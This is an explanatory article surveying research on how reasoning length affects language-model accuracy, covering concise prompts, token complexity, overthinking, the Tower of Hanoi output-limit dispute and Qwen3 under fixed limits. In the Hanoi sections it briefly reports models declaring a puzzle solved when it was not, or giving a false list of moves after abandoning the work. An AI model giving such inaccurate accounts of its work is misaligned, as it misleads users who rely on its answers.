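Only some models have effort settings, but a user can ask any chat model for shorter reasoning in the prompt, for instance with "Be concise" or a word limit. Unlike an output limit, this request lets the model plan a shorter solution and still give an answer. However, the model may leave out a necessary step.

### Early results with "Be concise"

*The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (Renze and Guven, 2024) compared two prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten tests. One prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and included a fully explained example. The other added "Be concise" and used a shorter example. The concise prompt made responses 48.7% shorter on average. Accuracy fell by 2.95% for GPT-3.5 and rose by 0.25% for GPT-4, and neither change was statistically significant.

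The exception was mathematics, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69% on the two tests. The average over ten tests largely hid this loss. GPT-4 had no significant loss in mathematics, but it answered at least half of all the questions correctly on every attempt, which made small losses harder to detect.

Halving the length of GPT-4's responses cut its cost for the 1,000 questions by only 23.49%, from $26.90 to $20.58, because the prompts cost more than the responses.

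### Thirty-one prompts compared

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on five models, using three sets of 500 mathematics questions (MATH-500 and samples from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro). Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens, steps or Chinese characters, and others changed the style. When told not to use proper grammar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began one solution with "lemme help u with this".

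The table shows results for two of the models on the MMLU-Pro questions.

| Instruction | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, tokens | Llama 3.3 70B, correct | Llama 3.3 70B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 41.8% | 9 | 42.6% | 20 |
| Think step by step | 80.8% | 585 | 74.4% | 551 |
| Be concise | 80.4% | 415 | 76.6% | 442 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 | 74% | 363 |
| Abbreviate words | 74.2% | 275 | 70.2% | 327 |
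| No spaces or line breaks | 78.8% | 248 | 67.2% | 330 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79.4% | 221 | 63.4% | 304 |
| No proper grammar | 78.8% | 189 | 68.4% | 217 |
| Only bullet points | 75.0% | 185 | 70.0% | 193 |

Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length for 31 prompts, and almost all of them lay close to a single curve that rises steeply and then flattens. GPT-4o's accuracy rose 37 points as the average length increased from 9 to 189 tokens, but only two more points from 189 to 585. The researchers concluded that the length of the reasoning affects accuracy far more than its format.

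The format of the reasoning still matters in some cases. Llama did worse with 304 tokens of numbers and equations than with 193 tokens of bullet points. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini scored 92.0% with 77 tokens of numbers and equations but 72.8% with 121 tokens of abbreviated words. Abbreviations may save few tokens because a common word is often a single token, while an unusual spelling can take several. Lee and colleagues note that the curve fits best for stronger models and easier tests, and that it should hold only for reasonably informative text, not for blank space.

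### Token complexity

The researchers also looked at single questions. For most of them, they found a length below which a model usually failed and above which it usually succeeded, whatever the format. They call this length the question's token complexity, meaning the fewest tokens in which a given model can solve it. If t is the length of a response and τ is the token complexity, their hypothesis is that

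the answer is correct if and only if t ≥ τ.

On one MATH-500 question, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 prompts fitted the rule. The threshold depends on the model as well as the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 97% and 95% on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but their average thresholds, or token complexities, were about 18 and 42 tokens.

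Thresholds on length alone correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong across all the models and tests. These figures make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same answers it then classified. If 28 of the 31 prompts lead to a correct answer on a question, a threshold low enough to predict success every time is already right in 90% of cases. A stricter test would set the thresholds using some of the prompts and predict the results of the others.

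Theoretical work also supports the idea of a minimum length. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of how language models process information, that some tasks need reasoning tokens at least in proportion to the size of the input. One such task is deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

### A word limit on easy and hard questions

Suppose that five questions have the token complexities shown below, and that the user asks for at most 75 words, or about 100 tokens. (The numbers are invented, and the model keeps to the limit.)

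| Question | Token complexity | Response to "Think step by step" | Response with a 75-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 120 tokens, right | 40 tokens, right |
| B | 40 | 160 tokens, right | 70 tokens, right |
| C | 90 | 220 tokens, right | 100 tokens, right |
| D | 180 | 300 tokens, right | 100 tokens, wrong |
| E | 350 | 500 tokens, right | 100 tokens, wrong |
| Total | 675 | 1,300 tokens, 5 right | 410 tokens, 3 right |

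On A, B and C, the limit removes only text that the model didn't need, so accuracy doesn't fall. On D and E, the model shortens its reasoning too much and uses 200 tokens on two wrong answers. A test of mostly easy questions would show much shorter outputs and almost no loss of accuracy.

If each question's token complexity were known in advance, a model could answer all five questions in 675 tokens, or A to D in 325. Lee and colleagues used this idea to estimate how short responses could be without losing accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, they estimated an average of about 18 tokens, compared with 200 for "Think step by step" and 136 for "Be concise". Across the models and tests, "Be concise" shortened responses by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, while the estimated ideal was a factor of 2.6 to 11.2.

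No real prompt is likely to reach this ideal, because the model would have to know how much reasoning a question needs before solving it. Han and colleagues proposed asking the model to estimate a token budget and then reason within it. In a test on GPT-4o, this did slightly worse than telling the model not to use proper grammar, a prompt that also made it write more on harder questions. Asking for a direct answer, and requesting steps only if that answer was wrong, worked better and came close to the ideal. However, this method needs a reliable way to recognise wrong answers, which most users don't have.

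### Requested and actual length

Models follow requests about length only roughly. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 98 tokens on GSM8K when the prompt asked for only the final answer, and it scored 88.6%, so it presumably wrote out steps for many questions anyway. *From Long to Lean* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect called token elasticity, in which requesting too small a token budget may make the output longer.

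A model that does shorten its reasoning may answer less accurately. *From Long to Short* (2025) varied the maximum number of steps that Llama 3.1 8B could use on MATH-500. The model's responses became shorter as the limit tightened, but under strict limits it tended to keep them short at the expense of correctness.

A prompt's tone can also change token use. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) compared seven tones and found that token use differed by up to 44.3%, though the rude prompt also told the model not to "give any extra text".

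### Overthinking and the best number of steps

Extra reasoning takes more time and money, and research on overthinking (reasoning that continues past the point where it helps) suggests that it can also come with more errors. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per response, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,066. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

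Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, compared solutions of different lengths from the same model. To vary length, they put worked examples with three levels of detail in the prompt, and they collected 60 solutions to each question. They did not ask for a set length, because a model may ignore the request or pad its text, and they avoided output limits because truncation would make long solutions look worse. They measured length in steps, counting each line as one step.

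Accuracy rose with the number of steps and then fell. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. These figures are rough because they come from 30 questions per model, with step counts grouped in fives. On the same set, the best length also grew with difficulty in all five models for which the researchers report it. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found the same growth in three smaller Qwen2.5 models.

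In a more controlled test, Wu and colleagues trained small transformers to add lists of numbers, using a symbol in the prompt to set how many additions the model performed in each step. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. The researchers set the number of steps themselves, so the longer solutions were not a result of harder sums.

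Their explanation is that every step can go wrong in two ways. The model can set up the step incorrectly, for instance by miscopying the remaining numbers, or it can set it up correctly and miscalculate. If σ is the chance of the first error, E the chance of the second, N the number of steps and α a constant, accuracy is

A(N) = α[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ.

More steps make each calculation easier, which lowers E, but also give the model more chances to set one up incorrectly. The next table applies the formula to a sum with 12 additions, using invented error rates, a σ of 2% and an α of 1.

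| Steps | Additions per step | Chance of miscalculating a step (E) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 18% | 65% |
| 4 | 3 | 1% | 89% |
| 12 | 1 | 0% | 78% |

Four steps work best for this model. A stronger model that miscalculated only 1% of the six-addition steps would score 94% with two steps, so its best solution would be shorter. However, the formula assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, and it has no separate term for a model correcting its own mistakes.

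### Long reasoning as a symptom

A model may also write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at the same question and found that the shortest was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics tests. This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but an attempt may still have become long because it started badly and the model kept trying to correct it.

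Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the effect of a response's length from the effect of its plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, longer responses were less accurate before matching, with a correlation of −0.252, but the relationship almost disappeared when the plans matched.

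On MATH-500, the longer response was 0.5 points less accurate on average across 13 reasoning models from various developers, but 1.9 points more accurate for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Models without reasoning training showed no clear effect on MATH-500, but two of them gained 4.6 and 7.9 points from longer responses on the easier GSM8K.

The researchers then had a language model label the extra text in the longer responses without telling it which answers were correct. Longer responses that won restated or elaborated on a point no more often than those that lost, but they checked results more often, both for the DeepSeek models and for other reasoning models. This association doesn't prove that the checks produced the correct answers.

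In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave four models short and long versions of the same reasoning, with the numbers hidden so that the models could not copy the answer. The longer versions typically raised accuracy by one to four points in pairs that a language model had judged to match. In a related test, padding the short version with fluent but irrelevant text helped little or not at all, like the strings of dots in the 2022 experiments.

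Other research on checking seems to conflict with this finding. A newsletter summary by arxiviq, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, describes a study of ten reasoning models in which less reviewing of earlier steps was generally associated with higher accuracy. Both findings could be true if checking helps on a given plan but models check most when a solution is going badly.

### Whether the three accounts agree

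The results on token complexity, the best number of steps and the value of checking can all be true, because the researchers varied different things. Lee and colleagues mostly shortened responses, sometimes until the model had no room for steps it needed. Wu and colleagues also looked at solutions with more steps than the model needed. Wang and Reid kept the plan the same and varied how much the model wrote while following it. A model therefore needs enough tokens to carry out its plan, and beyond that, the value of more text depends on what it contains.

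The comparison rules out the strictest version of each account. If token complexity were an exact threshold, every response above it would be right, and accuracy could never fall as reasoning grew longer. The 31 prompts were poorly suited to detecting such a fall, because most asked for less text than "Think step by step" produces. Even so, GPT-4o scored 97.4% on GSM8K with 76 tokens of numbers and equations, but 92.8% with 266 tokens of ordinary steps.

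The evidence that long reasoning causes errors is also weaker than the raw correlations suggest. The addition experiment showed that needless steps can lower accuracy, but it used small models that had not been trained to check their work. In larger models, much of the apparent harm disappeared when Wang and Reid compared responses with matching plans. That comparison excluded cases in which a model switched plans, so they could not measure how often a long search corrects a bad start or leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

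## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over output limits

When the answer is a number or a letter, a model can shorten its reasoning and still give a complete answer. In some tasks, the answer itself runs to thousands of tokens, and shortening it makes it wrong. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used puzzles of this kind to argue that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. Critics replied that the models had reached their output limits or had chosen to stop early.

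### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make larger step by step without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into the one empty space.
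- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size and allowed these models up to 64,000 tokens per response. The answer had to list every move. A simulator carried out the moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

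With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then fell to zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly changed the number of disks at which this happened. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning until they neared the point of collapse, then wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

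### The length of a complete answer

To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the list of moves.

A move in the required format looks like [1, 0, 2], which means disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Lawsen (2025) counts each move as 10 tokens in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the Apple paper. The last column of the table allows for a second copy of the list of moves, because Apple instructed the models to include the complete list in their reasoning too.

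| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 20,971,500 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model can write the full list of moves once for up to 12 disks, or twice for up to 11. Apple's tests originally went up to 20 disks, where the list is more than 160 times the token limit, so a score of zero at that size does not measure reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for more than 12 disks. At eight disks, however, the list uses only 4% of the limit.

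### Lawsen's reply and its second version

Lawsen wrote the reply largely with Claude Opus, and many readers took it for ordinary research. In a journal-club post with the same title as Apple's paper, Shin (2025) first attributed the reply to Anthropic researchers and later added a correction. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's admission that the reply was meant as obvious satire. Some of its objections are still sound.

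The first version assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves so far after every move. At 10 tokens per move, a solution with M moves takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens. Seven disks would then need 81,280 tokens, so the models would have reached their output limits at the same number of disks where they began to fail.

Commenters pointed out that the models don't write their solutions this way. In the second version, Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix and counted a single list of moves instead, which put the largest solvable puzzle at 12 to 13 disks for a 64,000-token limit. The upper figure is too high, since 13 disks need 81,910 tokens, and the estimate leaves no room for reasoning. Lawsen also corrected a mismatch in the first version, which stated 5 tokens per move but used 10 in its formulas.

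The second version says only that the Hanoi tests "risk exceeding" the output limit, and it accepts that most models failed well before reaching it. Lawsen kept the conclusion but now argued that the models understood the puzzle and chose not to write out such a long answer, which the scoring program counted as a failure to reason. The evidence was a response from someone else's replication, in which the model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

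Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. Apple's paper gives a boat capacity of three for all the larger puzzles, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes too. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. Neither an impossible puzzle nor an output limit can explain that failure.

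The wording of the prompt may partly explain the models' poor results on the river-crossing puzzle. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models did much better when the prompt used the puzzle's traditional characters, such as missionaries and cannibals, instead of actors and agents. With the familiar names, the models may have recalled a published solution.

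### A program and a list of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reportedly wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

Such a function needs only the three-part method described above, and it is the same length for 15 disks as for three. It shows that a model can state the method, whereas a list of moves shows whether the model can apply the method hundreds of times without making errors in the disks' positions. Sprague and colleagues drew the same distinction between planning and execution in mathematics.

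The distinction also explains why including the solution method in Apple's prompt didn't help. The Hanoi method is widely published, so the models presumably already knew it and failed to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues later repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But they supplied a search method that tries moves and backs up from dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution.

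In their response to critics, Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Banning tools is a fair way to test execution, but the results don't justify a general conclusion about reasoning, because a model can understand a procedure and still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand repetitions.

### Errors and early stops at eight to ten disks

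The position of the first wrong move is the best evidence against the output limit as the cause of the failures. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. At 10 tokens per move, the ten-disk error comes about 1,000 tokens into the list. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking off. On a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves, the model made an illegal move at move 23, continued, and wrote at move 63 that all the disks were in place.

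Accuracy can fall suddenly to zero without a sudden change in how the model works. A model with a 1% chance of error on every move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. A test of 25 runs with nine disks would usually record no successes.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choice caused the collapse by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% at the usual setting. Random choice is therefore an unlikely cause, though a model can still make errors without it.

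The 18.2% figure can't be a share of 25 runs, which would be a multiple of 4%, but it matches 4 out of 22. The researchers say they left out responses that didn't follow the requested format, which probably accounts for the difference. They don't say whether they left out unfinished answers for this reason or counted them as wrong.

Other testers also found that models did not work through long puzzles move by move. In the LessWrong reproduction, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded that the task needed too many tokens, then explained the correct method and wrote an incorrect list of moves without working through it. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave DeepSeek-R1 one of Apple's ten-disk prompts. Early in its reasoning, the model concluded that writing out 1,023 moves by hand was impossible and looked for a shortcut.

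This behaviour explains the drop in reasoning length much better than truncation does, since a truncated response uses all the available tokens. As Goedecke points out, the eight-disk and ten-disk puzzles also test different things, because the model works through the first but tries to avoid working through the second. A score of zero at ten disks therefore combines wrong moves with abandoned attempts, which a tester would have to count separately.

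But a decision to stop doesn't excuse every failure. A response that describes the list as too long and offers a program instead is accurate, but if it then includes a false list, the answer is wrong regardless of what the model understood. These observations also don't show that the model would have succeeded if it had kept going.

### Breaking the puzzle into short requests

If the length of the answer is the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. Over ten trials per puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from around eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, and since no single request called for a long answer, a decision to avoid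 a long list does not easily explain the drop. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on and often made legal moves that shifted disks back and forth.

The same researchers tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The solution takes 197 crossings, so this model could write a long, correct answer when the pattern was easy to maintain.

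Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the Tower of Hanoi further, into single moves, and solved it with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a separate request for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

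Voting works because it reduces a small error rate very quickly. If a response is right with probability p, the required lead is k votes and the puzzle has s moves, Meyerson and colleagues give the chance of a perfect solution as

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each step has only one possible wrong answer. If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle is almost zero when an answer needs a lead of one vote to win, 35% when it needs two and 99.9% when it needs three.

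The system also used a low output limit to catch errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore set the limit at 750 tokens, discarded any response that exceeded it or had the wrong format, and asked again. They did not count overlong responses as wrong answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure at eight disks therefore doesn't show that short requests can't work. Its test had no voting and followed Apple's original prompts, which don't state the strategy. Starting from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder without the previous move, because the model has to work out which part of the solution it is in. But the million-move result doesn't show that a model can keep track of a long sequence, because software stored the position and passed it on.

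### Long tasks after the dispute

Later research has focused on execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a simple task and had them answer without reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and compared ways of carrying it out. Making one request per move generally worked better than asking for a single long response. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where it did better when it could choose how many moves to write before starting a new request.

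In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any move, so voting could correct its errors. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got most moves right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time. On those few moves, it typically lost count in a long row of identical checkers and left one out. More votes can't correct these errors, because the wrong answer gets the most votes.

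When the model's votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method has it predict eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, then combines the results. On a 195-move puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero with ordinary voting to 76%. Each solution took about 7 million tokens on average, compared with 1.5 million for voting. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that giving each checker its own number might prevent the miscounting. Claude's system prompt once included a similar instruction to number letters.

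The output limit explains only part of what Apple reported. A full list of moves doesn't fit within the limit for 13 or more disks, or for 12 if the model also writes the list in its reasoning. The limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks or on short River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles, where the models made errors in execution. However, a small error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse, and suitable software can correct many of the errors. Some models also stopped trying at around nine or ten disks, but the published scores don't show how often. Pushkin and Abbé's single-response tests include newer models than Apple's, but they ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, so either model might get further at a higher setting.

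## Qwen3 and other models under a fixed output limit

Most models in the Tower of Hanoi tests went wrong long before they reached the output limit. On ordinary mathematics problems, the limit can reduce accuracy far more, because a model that would have solved nearly all of them may still be reasoning when it runs out of tokens. *The Coupling Tax* measures this loss by running Qwen3-8B in thinking and non-thinking mode under the same limits. The title refers to the fact that reasoning and answer share one limit, so every token of reasoning leaves one fewer for the answer.

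### Thinking and non-thinking mode with equal limits

| Test | Output limit (tokens) | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
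| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

(BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks. The five used here involve logic, dates, causes and keeping track of objects.)

On GSM8K, thinking mode scored 36.2 percentage points below non-thinking mode with a 512-token output limit and matched it only at a limit of 2,048. At that limit, both modes were right about 93% of the time, but thinking mode used 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 for non-thinking mode.

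Non-thinking mode here still involves written reasoning, since about 150 tokens is enough to write out the solution to a school word problem, whereas a direct answer can be a single token. The comparison is therefore between short and long reasoning, and isn't evidence against writing steps. Verma's prompt led the same model to write solutions about twice as long in non-thinking mode, so a 256-token limit hurt results far more there.

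Thinking mode scores higher than non-thinking mode once the output limit is high enough. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model follows three objects through a series of swaps. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 88.8% in non-thinking mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. With 2,048 tokens, it scored 94.8% in non-thinking mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. On questions about dates, thinking mode ended up about 30 points ahead.

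### Accuracy under a limit as a weighted average

Every response either finishes within the limit or gets cut off, so

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy if finished) + (share cut off × accuracy if cut off).

If F is the share that finishes, c the accuracy of finished responses and t the accuracy of cut-off ones, this is

A = Fc + (1 − F)t.

With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The other 62.6% hit the limit, and the scoring program marked 31.8% of them correct. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%, which is the measured score. The match only confirms that the figures are consistent, since the formula would hold for any division of the responses into two groups. This division shows that thinking mode lost points almost entirely on unfinished responses.

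The model's reasoning is short mostly on easy questions, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that it would have solved nearly everything with a higher output limit. *The Coupling Tax* treats a natural stop as a sign, available without extra computation, that the answer is right. This works well on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, only 78.7% of the finished responses in one run were correct.

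Cut-off responses could still score because the program fell back on the last number in the text. The paper reports that accuracy drops below 6% without such help and concludes that truncated reasoning rarely contains a readable answer. But the low figure seems to reflect how few responses of any kind used an explicit "Final answer" phrase. Only 6.1% of all responses contained one, and 93.8% of those were right, which comes to 5.7% of all responses. A rule that required the phrase would therefore also have rejected most of the responses that finished and were correct.

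### How many responses have to finish

Thinking mode catches up when its accuracy equals n, the accuracy of non-thinking mode under the same limit:

Fc + (1 − F)t = n

F(c − t) = n − t

F = (n − t) / (c − t).

For GSM8K with 512 tokens, this share is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 61.3 / 67.2, or about 91%. If cut-off responses were always wrong, it would be 93.1 / 99.0, or 94%. A limit set at the median response length is therefore much too low. The median thinking response on GSM8K was 540 tokens, so a limit of 540 would have cut off half of them. With 2,048 tokens, 92.8% finished and the two modes tied, which is close to what the formula implies.

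A tester can use the formula to choose a limit from a small trial. In 20 trials of 50 GSM8K questions each, it predicted accuracy on the full test with a typical error of 3.5 points. The prediction assumes that c and t stay roughly the same when the limit changes, which may not hold on harder tests. Raising the limit on MATH-500 from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens increased the accuracy of cut-off responses from 17.8% to 36.5%, presumably because more of them had reached a result before the cut. A forecast from the lower limit was off by about 12 points.

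The scores also vary from run to run, even though the researchers removed random token choice. Another run of thinking mode with 512 tokens on GSM8K scored 65.2% instead of 56.9%, and the researchers warn of differences of five to ten points between runs on different hardware. Such variation is far too small to explain a gap of 36 points, but it could easily account for the 2.4 points by which thinking mode led on MATH-500 with 4,096 tokens.

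### Whether larger models lose more

*The Coupling Tax* also concludes that the loss grows with model size. With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 36.2 points in thinking mode, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 77.1. But the larger model is also from a later generation, and the pattern changes when the results are grouped by generation.

| Model | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode | Loss (points) |
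|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 |

(The Qwen3-32B result comes from 120 questions, the others from all 1,319.)

Tripling model size made no difference within Qwen3.5, and quadrupling it within Qwen3 added two points, which is less than the variation between runs. The loss doubled from the Qwen3 8B model to the Qwen3.5 9B model, which is almost the same size but from a different generation.

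The length explanation still holds. Qwen3.5-9B's median response was 993 tokens long, compared with 540 for Qwen3-8B, and only 56.3% of its responses finished within 2,048 tokens. Models that reason at greater length lose more accuracy under a given limit. A developer who moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 and keeps the old limit could see accuracy fall sharply even though the new model is no less capable.

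### Separate allowances for reasoning and answer

If the trouble is that reasoning uses up the tokens for the answer, the answer can have its own. The researchers let the model reason up to one limit. If it had not finished by then, they passed the question and the unfinished reasoning to the same model in non-thinking mode, with a separate allowance for the answer. Finished responses stay as they are, so the gain over a shared allowance is

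(1 − F)(e − t),

where e is the accuracy of the answers that the model gives from unfinished reasoning. The gain should shrink as more responses finish.

They built this step into a method called IRIS, which first tries each question in non-thinking mode with a short limit and accepts the answer if the response finishes. On MATH-500, IRIS accepted answers to 216 of the 500 questions this way, before any long reasoning. For comparison, they ran a system with the same first step but a single output limit shared by the reasoning and the answer.

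| Method on MATH-500 | Limit of 2,048 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode only | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Thinking mode only | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Short attempt, then thinking with a shared allowance | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| Short attempt, then thinking with a separate answer allowance | 67.2% | 74.0% |

(In the last row, the limit applies to the reasoning, and the answer allowance comes on top.)

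With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 259 questions ended in unfinished reasoning, and a separate allowance for the answer raised the score by 12.2 points. With 4,096 tokens, 157 questions ended that way, and the separate allowance added 2.2 points. A larger answer allowance of 512 tokens, with a second try when the program could not read the answer clearly, raised the score at the higher limit to 78.8%. The same set-up scored 72.4% when the reasoning and the answer shared one limit.

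A separate token allowance recovers much of the accuracy that thinking mode loses to truncation, but simpler methods often do as well. With 2,048 tokens for reasoning, IRIS still scored just below ordinary non-thinking mode and produced nearly three times as much output. Taking the most common of five non-thinking answers scored 76.6% on MATH-500, which was not significantly different statistically from the 78.8% scored by the version that used about as many tokens. On GSM8K, IRIS scored 91.4% with an average of 204 tokens. The paper compares this with 87.5% for non-thinking mode limited to 256 tokens, but raising that limit to 512 gave 93.1% with an average of 152.

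The best result on MATH-500 was 83.6%, with about 3,500 tokens per question, and came from combining the approaches. The researchers kept the most common non-thinking answer when at least three of five attempts agreed, and otherwise used the improved version of IRIS. Long reasoning was most useful where the short attempts disagreed. On those 85 questions, IRIS was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for voting.

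### Reasoning cut short in four other models

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Broken Chains* that partial reasoning can be worse than none. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. Different prompts asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning only in code, reasoning only in comments, or an answer with no reasoning.

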